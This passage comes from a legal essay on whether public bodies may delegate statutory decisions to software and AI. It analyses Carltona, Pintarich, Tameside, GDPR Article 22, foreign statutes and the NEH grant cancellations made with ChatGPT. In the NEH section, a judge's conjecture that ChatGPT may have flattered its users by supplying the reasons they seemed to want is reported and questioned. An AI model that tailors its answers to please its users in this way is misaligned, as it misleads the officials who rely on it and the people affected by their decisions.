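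Casale's other limit, from *Bourgass*, is that the minister must be able to answer for what happens. A court should therefore look closely at whether a department can supervise a system it bought from a private company.

Casale would go further and apply the principle to some outputs that an official later approves. If a council must house a child "in need", it should make the finding of need itself, as well as the final decision, and not leave that finding to a machine. This step is more speculative. One of the cases Casale relies on, about whether South Yorkshire was "a substantial part of the United Kingdom", mainly concerned how closely a court should review a public body's own assessment and had little to do with who inside that body could make it.

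Lord Greene's reasons for the *Carltona* principle apply fairly well to software. A department that handles millions of cases needs help even more than the wartime ministries did. Parliament can question a minister about choosing bad software, just as it can about choosing too junior an official. A department can also alter or switch off software it controls, whereas the minister in *Bourgass* could not tell a governor what to decide.

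But the principle developed around people, which Illingworth considers the biggest difficulty because Lord Griffiths required suitable seniority. On Illingworth's reading, a minister must consciously entrust the power to someone and be able to rationally accept responsibility for the result. That is hard when nobody can explain a system's refusals. In 2020, Illingworth doubted that a minister could lawfully hand a decision to a machine without first being satisfied that its decisions were explicable, fair and unbiased.

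Sales is more cautious still. In his November 2025 lecture, he warned against assuming that *Carltona*, which gives ministers an implied power, extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a human does. The second warning would affect a Director whose statute allows delegation to "any officer of the agency". In either case, legislators will often not have thought about automation, and in older statutes they cannot have done.

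Sales therefore thinks a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. He thinks the question may matter little where an official actively decides and uses AI as an aid, but that it becomes serious where the official only supervises from a distance or takes no part.

Sales leaves the answer open. English courts treat a statute as "always speaking", which lets them apply old words to new technology. A judge could therefore conclude that a modern department acts through its software as well as its staff. Willis's presumption that the official named in a statute must act personally supports the opposite conclusion.

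*Carltona* would also be awkward for claimants to rely on. Casale uses it mainly to restrict machines, but it began as a permission, and a department would rely on it as one. If a court held that a risk score was unsuitable for deportation decisions under *Carltona*, it would imply that the principle could authorise a suitable score for smaller matters. Claimants who think Parliament never agreed to automation would do better to argue that *Carltona* does not apply to machines.

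### Decisions without a human conclusion

The view that a decision requires a human mental process comes mainly from the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The case was about a power, much like the Director's, to cancel some or all of the interest on a late tax bill.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and an officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men by telephone. Pintarich may have believed afterwards that one lump sum would settle the whole debt. But Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest.

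On 8 December Celantano typed details into a template, and a computer system produced a letter and sent it from another location. He did not read it. The letter carried the Deputy Commissioner's name and set out an agreement to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

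Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured him. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally has two elements, a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked authority to cancel so much. The letter was therefore not a decision about the interest.

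The majority accepted that people might see this as unfair, and that it left taxpayers less able to rely on official letters. They thought the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to recur often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but warned that this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. On that approach, a tax demand from a dog catcher would not be a decision, but a letter from the responsible tax officer would be, even if the officer had not meant to send it in that form. Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without checking.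 An agency could not disown such a letter by explaining what its officer had meant.

Kerr also noted that the bank had lent the money because of the letter. Nobody had argued the point, so he did not base his conclusion on it.

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) calls the refusal a missed opportunity. She doubts that such errors will stay rare as agencies automate more of their work.

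A broader objection is that the majority's view could let agencies escape review. Australia's main judicial review statute applies to a "decision" under an enactment. *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (Ng 2021) argues that a result produced without human involvement would probably not qualify, which gives departments a "perverse incentive" to automate. The Constitution also allows claims against an "officer of the Commonwealth", but courts have understood that phrase to mean a formally appointed natural person. The paper proposes amending the review statute so that a "decision" includes one that an automated system makes in whole or part.

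The risk is real, but the judgment is narrower than the objection suggests. The majority were deciding whether the tax office had cancelled the interest. They found that the cases on what courts may review gave limited help, if any, and accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every issue. The case also involved a letter template and an officer who intended to decide later, not a system that an agency had set up to decide in his place.

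The absence of a decision also happened to help the agency, because the letter had favoured its recipient. Suppose instead that Ms Reed receives an automated refusal and a court holds that nobody decided anything. Her waiver request would then still be pending, and she could ask the court to order the Director to consider it. An agency that automated its refusals to avoid review might therefore have no valid refusals. But this would help only claimants who went to court, and most people would simply pay.

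English law has no clear equivalent of the Australian test. Casale notes that English courts have usually reviewed the final outcome without requiring proof of a mental element. An English claimant may therefore have less trouble bringing an automated result before a court, but must still show that the public body lacked the power to produce it by automation.

### A calculator, a score and an agent

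The three views lead to different results depending on the system that Ms Reed's agency uses.

A calculator could work out her debt by comparing what the agency paid with what it owed her for each of the eight months. The instrument view fits this well because the law determines the answer and anyone can check the figure by hand. *Carltona* adds little, because the agency has not handed over any choice. Even the majority's approach in *Pintarich* would cause difficulty only if the statute required an official to make a formal finding about the debt.

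A calculation can still hide a legal choice. In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the benefits system averaged people's annual incomes from tax records into fortnightly amounts, so someone who had worked for half the year could seem to have earned wages while claiming benefits. Ng puts the number of people with wrong or inflated debts at more than 450,000, and a court declared the automated decisions irrational. The arithmetic was simple, but the method people had chosen was at fault, and the law on delegation would not have covered that fault.

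The second system is a score from 0 to 100, based on past waiver decisions. If an official actually weighs the score together with the claimant's file before deciding, the system can reasonably be called an instrument. If the agency automatically refuses everyone who scores below 40, that label becomes misleading. The score measures resemblance to past cases, but the statutory test is hardship. A manager chose the cutoff, and nobody has considered whether this debt would cause this claimant hardship.

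Under *Carltona*, the agency would have to explain why such a score was good enough for the decision and who could answer for it. Under the reasoning in *Pintarich*, the manager's general conclusion about low scores would probably not be enough, because the majority looked for a conclusion on the particular application.

The third system is a language-model agent that reads the hospital letter, compares Ms Reed's lost pay with her savings and sends a refusal. The instrument view is weakest here, because Coglianese and Lehr were writing about systems that predict or measure something an agency has defined. This system has to decide what the agency left undefined, including whether modest savings outweigh a loss of pay every fortnight, and the legislature gave that choice to the Director.

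The comparison with an official is much better, because the agent does the work of a junior hardship officer. But a suitably senior official has a record that others can assess, whereas a supplier may replace the model behind the agent within hours. A Director who had carefully tested the old version would know much less about the new one.

A court following *Pintarich* would not need to decide whether such a system thinks. The majority asked whether the Deputy Commissioner or any of his delegates had reached a conclusion, and a language model is neither the Deputy Commissioner nor one of his delegates. People may disagree about whether the system thinks, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, quoted in the Australian Parliament's *Automated decision-making*, already describes some tools as able to "predict and deliberate".

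The comparison suggests that courts should focus mainly on what the system decides in each case. Using a system to apply an answer that the law or an official has already fixed transfers no substantive decision. But if the system makes a choice that the statute gave to a named person, the reasons for restricting delegation apply in full, whether or not lawyers call it delegation, because the person the legislature chose has not exercised the judgment.

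### What legislatures have allowed

Legislatures can avoid much of this argument by stating who may use a computer and for what. The statutes differ widely, and several in effect adopt one of the three views.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments by Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, requires express legislative authority before a system makes an administrative decision under a statute. The statute must also identify, by position or title, a person who has ultimate responsibility. The Office's drafters typically provide that the law treats the system's decision as that person's own. The person is usually the minister or the head of the agency, but can sometimes be the agency itself, which seems inconsistent with the guidance's requirement for a natural person.

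Such a provision removes the problem in *Pintarich*, because there is legally a decision and a decision-maker even if no official thought about the case. Kerr cited an early example from 2011, on the registration of business names. According to Huggins, a journalist had counted 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies by July 2017. Ms Reed could hold the named official responsible, but that official may know nothing about her case, and the provision doesn't ensure that anyone has read her letter.

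The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also distinguishes decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgment, such as whether someone is "a fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. Departments that want to automate a judgment should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and Senate committees will examine whether the system could apply fixed criteria too rigidly.

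According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), a bill introduced on 14 May 2026 would permit automated decisions in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a modest role for computers in administrative tasks such as claims and payments.

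The bill appears to go further than that. Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, reports that it expressly covers cases where the decision-maker exercises discretion, makes an evaluative judgment or forms a state of mind. The statute would thus let a computer supply the state of mind that the majority in *Pintarich* found missing. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, objected that the bill offers minor safeguards on notice and transparency while weakening more basic protections for human discretion and oversight. One amendment would require the scheme's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026)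 covers a further set of amendments, which reached the Senate on 18 August.

The British Parliament has authorised computers to make official decisions in particular fields. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the Secretary of State's decisions under many benefits statutes. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 lets the tax authority use a computer for anything that tax legislation allows one of its officers to do. Parliament backdated that rule after taxpayers challenged automatic notices, arguing that the law required an officer to issue them.

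Neither section separates calculation from judgment. The sections also give limited support to the argument that the *Carltona* principle does not cover machines. If it did, the Secretary of State would not have needed section 2, so a court might infer that a statute which mentions only officials does not include computers. The support is limited because legislatures often enact provisions simply to remove doubt.

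German law sets a limit that British law does not. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated decision only if a law authorises it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Covilla, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*). It would therefore not permit full automation of the decision whether to waive Ms Reed's debt, which involves discretion, or whether she faces hardship, which involves assessment.

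Under such a rule, the agency could automate the decision on the £1,840 but not the decision on the waiver. However, Germany has separate provisions for benefits and tax decisions, and the one for benefits is looser. It allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case, but it does not specify who identifies that reason. Covilla reports that scholars have criticised section 35a for excluding automation even where it could help analyse complicated facts. The section does not stop officials from using AI to prepare decisions they make themselves.

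In Spain, Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers administrative acts that involve no public employee directly. It requires the administration to name in advance the body responsible for programming, supervising and auditing the system, and the body that will answer legal challenges. The article does not mention discretion, so Covilla concludes that agencies may automate discretionary decisions. Spain's non-binding Digital Rights Charter would require a statute to authorise such decisions first. Spanish scholars disagree on the issue, and some favour a total ban. Covilla would allow AI where discretion depends on correlations and predictions, as in choosing which fruit sellers to inspect. Using AI for that choice is much easier to defend than using it to predict who deserves a waiver.

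France's Constitutional Council focused on whether officials control the system. In decision 2018-765 DC, it held that an agency must master an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the case. An agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. This restriction addresses Casale's worry about systems that change after release. It is less relevant to a language model, which normally does not revise itself while in use. An agency using a language model would have more trouble meeting the duty to explain.

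Italian law comes close to adopting the instrument view. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 lets public bodies use AI as a tool to support their decisions, but the human official keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible. The article therefore rules out an AI agent that refuses waivers by itself, but it does not settle how much an official must do before the decision is really the official's own.

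### Reviews still under way

No country reviewing the general law has finished. The Law Commission for England and Wales took on its project in September 2025 as part of a new programme of ten. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (June 2026) still describes those projects as new and their benefits as potential. Until the project produces legislation, public bodies outside fields such as benefits and tax must rely on general principles and on warnings like Sales's.

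New Zealand's review is more recent. The Minister of Justice requested it, and in April 2026 the New Zealand Law Commission expected to begin around mid-year. Its president, Mark Hickford, said agencies were working out the legal risks separately. He was concerned about poor practice and government liability, but also about needless caution that discourages agencies from using good systems.

Australia has been working on a general framework for longer. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended legislation in 2023. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and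 federal agencies faces new rules* reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of a code of practice for the whole public service.

Independent MP Kate Chaney's page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) announces a private member's bill of 7 September that would make safeguards mandatory. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that month that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney's bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, and would regulate automation that other statutes authorise. The government's disability bill would authorise that kind of automation. If both bills passed, someone would have to work out which rule governs a discretionary decision about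 a person's disability support.

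## Officials who sign what a machine recommends

An agency that is not allowed to automate a judgment can still let a system propose the outcome and have an official approve it. Ms Reed's refusal is then signed by someone with authority to refuse. Agencies are expected to work this way under Italian law, among others. But a signature is weak evidence of who made a decision, and courts recognized this long before officials used computers.

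An official acts under dictation when he or she formally makes a decision but lets someone else determine it. The right person still holds the power on paper, so dictation can be harder to spot than delegation.

### Advice and dictation

In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a county council tied its cinema licences to the film censors' certificates. Sales quotes the court's objection to giving such control to a body "not possessed of statutory or constitutional authority".

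In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. The minister's policy was to refuse such applications unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The Minister of Agriculture objected, so the appeal failed. The court quashed that decision. The Minister of Housing was entitled to consult a colleague and to give the colleague's view great weight, but he had made it decisive, so the wrong minister had decided the appeal. (*Lavender* is also a case about rigid policies, which have their own rule.)

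The council in *Ellis* had kept no right to disagree, while the minister in *Lavender* had that right but a policy of never using it. An "override" button beside an AI recommendation would solve the first problem, but not the second if managers expected staff never to press it.

As Sales explains, courts have held that decision-makers may take advice from others provided the adviser does not dictate the result. He contrasts this with a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. If an officer weighs Ms Reed's savings against her lost pay, the decision is the officer's own, even if the software recommended the same result.

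The pressure on an official to accept a software recommendation comes from the people who design the work, since software cannot itself pressure an official as one minister might pressure another. Those people may give the official sixty files to clear in a day, or require a written justification for rejecting a recommendation but none for accepting it. A court looking for an instruction to follow the software would not find one, because nobody in the office gave one.

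### What the official must be able to show

Sales suggests that relying on a system could be lawful if the official can show real rather than token oversight of the decision. The official must also have the authority and competence to change the result, and must have considered all the relevant data.

An official may not have both the authority and the competence to correct a score. A new hardship officer may have permission to reject a score without knowing when it is likely to be wrong, while an experienced officer may recognise the mistake but need a manager's consent to correct it. The manager may know only what is on the form, yet the agency could argue that the manager is the real decision-maker.

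The condition about relevant data is the hardest to meet. An officer can meet it by reading the whole file instead of an AI summary, but then the agency saves much less time than it had hoped. Sales mentions a compromise in which the system raises "red flags" and a human looks closely at the flagged cases. That works if a person also decides the unflagged cases. If the agency refuses those automatically, the system has decided them.

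Sales also describes two ways an official can misuse an accurate recommendation. The official may follow it and ignore other matters that should affect the decision, or may use it for something it was not built to support. For instance, a score designed to predict whether people will repay a debt is a poor measure of whether repayment would cause hardship, since someone may repay on time by going without heating.

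An agency that had to prove all this in court would need records of what the officer opened, how long they spent on the file and how often staff departed from the system's proposals. Even then, a high rate of agreement could mean either that the officers had stopped thinking or that the system was good.

### Inquiring into the machine

An official may think carefully about a recommendation and still not know whether the system behind it works. English law's rule about decision-makers who know too little comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this rule should apply to AI.

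Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could manage in time, called its plan unreasonable and directed it to go ahead with the comprehensives.

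Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed at all, which is harder to establish than whether its selection procedure would be unsatisfactory. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

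Both halves of this test are useful for AI. A Director who treats resemblance to past waivers as a finding of hardship has answered the wrong question, even if the model is accurate.

Huq concentrates on the second half, arguing that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. Sales gives some idea of what the inquiry might include. He thinks courts should examine whether the official considered how the system performs in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how much weight to give factors outside the model, and how uncertain the causal connection is between the inputs and the prediction.

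However, the *Tameside* duty is easy to satisfy. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court said that what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's decision. The court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, which lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard. A claimant therefore cannot win just by showing that further inquiry would have been sensible.

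Paul Craig, whose textbook on English administrative law appeared in a new edition in 2025, doubts that this is strict enough. According to Huq, Craig argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because what a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the system may become so central that no reasonable authority would proceed without it. He can also cite *Balajigari*, a 2019 case in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider a discretion is, the more important it is for its holder to have the relevant information, since the Director's power to waive debts is wide.

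The *Wednesbury* standard and Craig's stricter review would lead to the same result if an agency had made no inquiry at all, but probably to different results if it had made a poor one. Suppose the Director reads a supplier's report saying that the system matched officials' past decisions in 94% of cases. Under *Wednesbury*, a judge might well decide that a reasonable authority could have stopped there. Under Craig's review, a judge could also ask how well the system handled carers' cases, or whether the officials' decisions had been right.

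Huq's approach is more practical because a claimant can use it now, without persuading a court to change the standard of review. But the deference in the *Wednesbury* standard rests partly on the assumption that public bodies understand their own work. That assumption is reasonable for a housing department deciding whether to visit a flat but weaker for a benefits agency judging a model that somebody else trained, so Craig's argument is stronger in the agency's case.

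### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Data-protection law makes its own distinction between human and automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

The present European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a social benefit has such an effect. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, if European or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Health data and other sensitive categories get further protection.

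Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2017, a public body cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve every score, because human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. This resembles the distinction between advice and dictation, but it protects a different interest. The public-law distinction is meant to ensure that the person Parliament chose makes the decision, while Article 22 can be satisfied by any competent human with real influence over it.

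The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores other businesses used to decide whether to deal with someone. As Rijo explains, the court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling matters for any agency that buys its scores. Suppose a company rates Ms Reed's hardship at 31 out of 100, and the agency's officials almost always follow the rating. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company may have made an automated decision when it produced the number, before an official opened the file. The official's later signature would not take the case outside Article 22. The main difficulty will be proving how strongly the officials relied on the score, because the agency holds the evidence.

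Breaches can be expensive. Rijo reports that automated decisions under Article 22 lay behind an €825 million fine on Uber.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR has generally permitted significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Those limits would probably apply to the letters about hospital appointments for Ms Reed's child. The safeguards, listed in Article 22C, must give the person information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

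These rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even when, as Huq points out, AI materially influenced the outcome. Ms Reed therefore has a statutory right to ask for a human if the system refuses her by itself, but if an official approves the same refusal after looking at it for a minute, the agency can say that a human was already involved. She would have to show that the official's involvement was not meaningful, and a letter with an official's name at the bottom would give her no reason to suspect this.

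Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This gives her some help because it leaves room for an argument like the one in SCHUFA, although that ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts.

### The humanities grants

An American case about research grants shows in unusual detail how officials put one person's name on decisions that others had made with help from a chatbot. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a federal district judge in New York, ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The evidence included emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

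Congress gave the power to make these grants to the chairperson of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship and public education. Before approving or rejecting an application, the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the chairperson and 26 private citizens. The council may let the chairperson act alone on grants of up to $30,000, but must review those decisions. Chairpersons accepted the council's advice more than 90% of the time because they trusted the expert review behind it. McMahon treated this as the system working as Congress designed it, so the high rate of agreement did not in itself suggest that chairpersons had stopped making the decisions themselves.

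Cancelling a grant was rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could remember only "a couple" of cases in roughly two decades, and in the examples he recalled, the recipients had broken the grant's terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), to the extent the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created inside the Executive Office of the President. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions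 for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

Fox then returned to the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications.

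ChatGPT classified a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses as related to DEI, on the ground that the writings would shed light on Jewish thought. It gave the same label to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only restated the description and added "#DEI". It also labelled a plan to digitise books with movable flaps as DEI, on the ground that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". It applied the label to discussions about Chinese American war veterans but not to a programme for veterans in West Texas, on the ground that the programme "focuses on veterans".

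McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is conjecture, and the answer about West Texas shows that ChatGPT did not always do so. The wording of the prompt explains much of ChatGPT's output without this theory, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity, especially when the person asking has not defined the word.

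Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to draw up its lists. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers. On 31 March Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

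McDonald replied the next day that DOGE should let projects continue where the spreadsheet's rationale showed no DEI component, but he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared around 40 from the Biden years, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

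The notices went out between 1 and 3 April in McDonald's name. DOGE staff drafted them and sent them from an email address outside the agency, and McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature. One version listed several grounds, including that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that recipients had failed to comply with the grant terms. DOGE had not examined whether any recipient had done so.

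### What the judge decided about DOGE and about ChatGPT

McMahon held that the cancellations were ultra vires because DOGE had made them and Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. The president's orders did not authorize the cancellations either, because they gave DOGE only an advisory role and could not create a power that Congress had withheld. The government had itself told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

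McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider". The judge called his signature "simply a fig leaf", citing his email to Fox, DOGE's refusal to spare the grants he wanted to keep, and his inability to explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. An English court would probably say that he acted under dictation, more plainly than the minister in *Lavender*, who had at least written the policy that bound him.

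This holding does not depend on AI. If Fox had read every application and chosen the grants by hand, DOGE would still have lacked the power to cancel them. If McDonald had asked ChatGPT the same question himself and acted on the answers, the finding about DOGE's authority would not have applied, though the recipients could still have raised other objections.

Nor did ChatGPT dictate the outcome to Fox and Cavanaugh. They cancelled some grants that they had never marked as DEI, because the Biden administration had awarded them. They used the machine's answers when those answers supported cancellation and went ahead without them when they didn't. Its main contribution was to supply grounds, and an official with a list of grounds can look as though he has examined each case. (Whether such grounds count as real reasons is a matter for the law on reason-giving.)

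The opinion is scathing about how DOGE used ChatGPT, but it does not hold that agencies are barred from using AI to review grants. It also does not decide whether relying on such thin material was arbitrary, which is the American question closest to *Tameside*. The recipients originally made that argument under the general statute on agency procedure, but the judge declined to exercise jurisdiction over those claims.

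McMahon found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration. The judge also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. ChatGPT mattered more directly to this second holding, since in hundreds of cases its rationale rested only on those characteristics. One grant supported a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that it was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

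The government could not blame the software for this. McMahon held that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in its official actions. This made the government responsible for a chatbot's answer once it copied the answer into a spreadsheet and acted on it. The agency's name on a letter, however, did not make DOGE's decision the agency's own. An agency therefore has little to gain from obscuring who, or what, chose the outcome.

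At first, the recipients could not prove any of this. In July 2025, before they had obtained internal documents, the same judge thought they had not shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The government initially produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and then about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller search. The London lightermen had also depended on disclosure.

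The judge barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to rescind them. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The scholarly societies have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) said the court would hear that appeal on 29 May.

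### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

McDonald could see that some of the rationales made no sense, but he lacked the power to act. Most rules on human oversight are instead written for officials who have that power and only need to notice the error. How often officials notice such errors is an empirical question.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green examined 41 policies and argued that they were fundamentally flawed because they relied on people to correct algorithms, although the research suggested that people were bad at judging when an algorithm was wrong. Green added that human oversight made it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and gave them somebody to blame when the systems failed. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm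 at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review the proposal before the agency could proceed.

Some evidence from working officials is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. They could work out the correct scores, which gave them a natural experiment. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could also compare the score with information from the calls and other records. An officer who sees only a score and a summary has much less chance of noticing an error.

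In three Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people, including 1,345 civil servants, followed advice no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a human expert. In one of the experiments, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but the researchers tested them shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually alert.

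These results qualify Green's argument without refuting it. Catching some errors, as the hotline staff did, is far from catching most of them, and the Dutch comparison shows only that people may defer just as much to a human expert. All three works predate the language models that agencies now use. A language model can write a fluent paragraph explaining why Ms Reed's savings outweigh her lost pay, and an officer may find that harder to doubt than a wrong score, which is only a number.

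There is also a case for letting officials defer. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) cites law professor Adam Samaha's argument that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost, especially from overworked officials. The article adds that AI could be the ultimate source of the recommendations they stamp. If the system decides hardship cases better than tired officers do, overriding it may make the average result worse.

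Samaha's argument is a good reason for a legislature to authorise automation openly, with whatever safeguards it chooses, but a poor reason to keep an official who does nothing. The public would be paying for a check that doesn't exist and, in Britain, may lose the rights that come with an automated decision. An agency that believes its officers do add something can test this cheaply by putting some deliberately wrong recommendations in the daily queue, counting how many the officers approve, and intercepting them before any letter goes out.

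## The rule against fettering discretion

Decision-makers fetter their discretion when they bind it in advance, by a rigid policy or a promise, and so no longer consider the individual case. Suppose that before Ms Reed applies, the Director has decided never to grant a waiver to anyone with more than £1,000 in savings. Her letter about the hospital appointments then cannot change the outcome. The Director acts unlawfully even if they decide every waiver in person and take orders from nobody.

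### Policies with room for exceptions

The leading English case arose from a 1960s scheme under which the British government could pay grants towards new industrial equipment. The responsible ministry had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but they cost only about £20 each. The ministry refused to pay, and the company argued that the policy unlawfully fettered the ministry's discretion.

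In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords decided for the ministry. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications will develop a policy, perhaps so precise that it amounts to a rule. He saw no objection as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry's officials had listened to everything the company put forward and then kept to their limit.

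The duty is light, because the authority has to consider the argument but need not accept it or even hold a hearing. Viscount Dilhorne thought it somewhat pointless to make officials consider applications that their policy would lead them to refuse. But Lord Reid thought an authority might sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing the policy itself. British Oxygen could have argued, for instance, that a limit on each item makes little sense for a company that buys cheap items by the hundred thousand.

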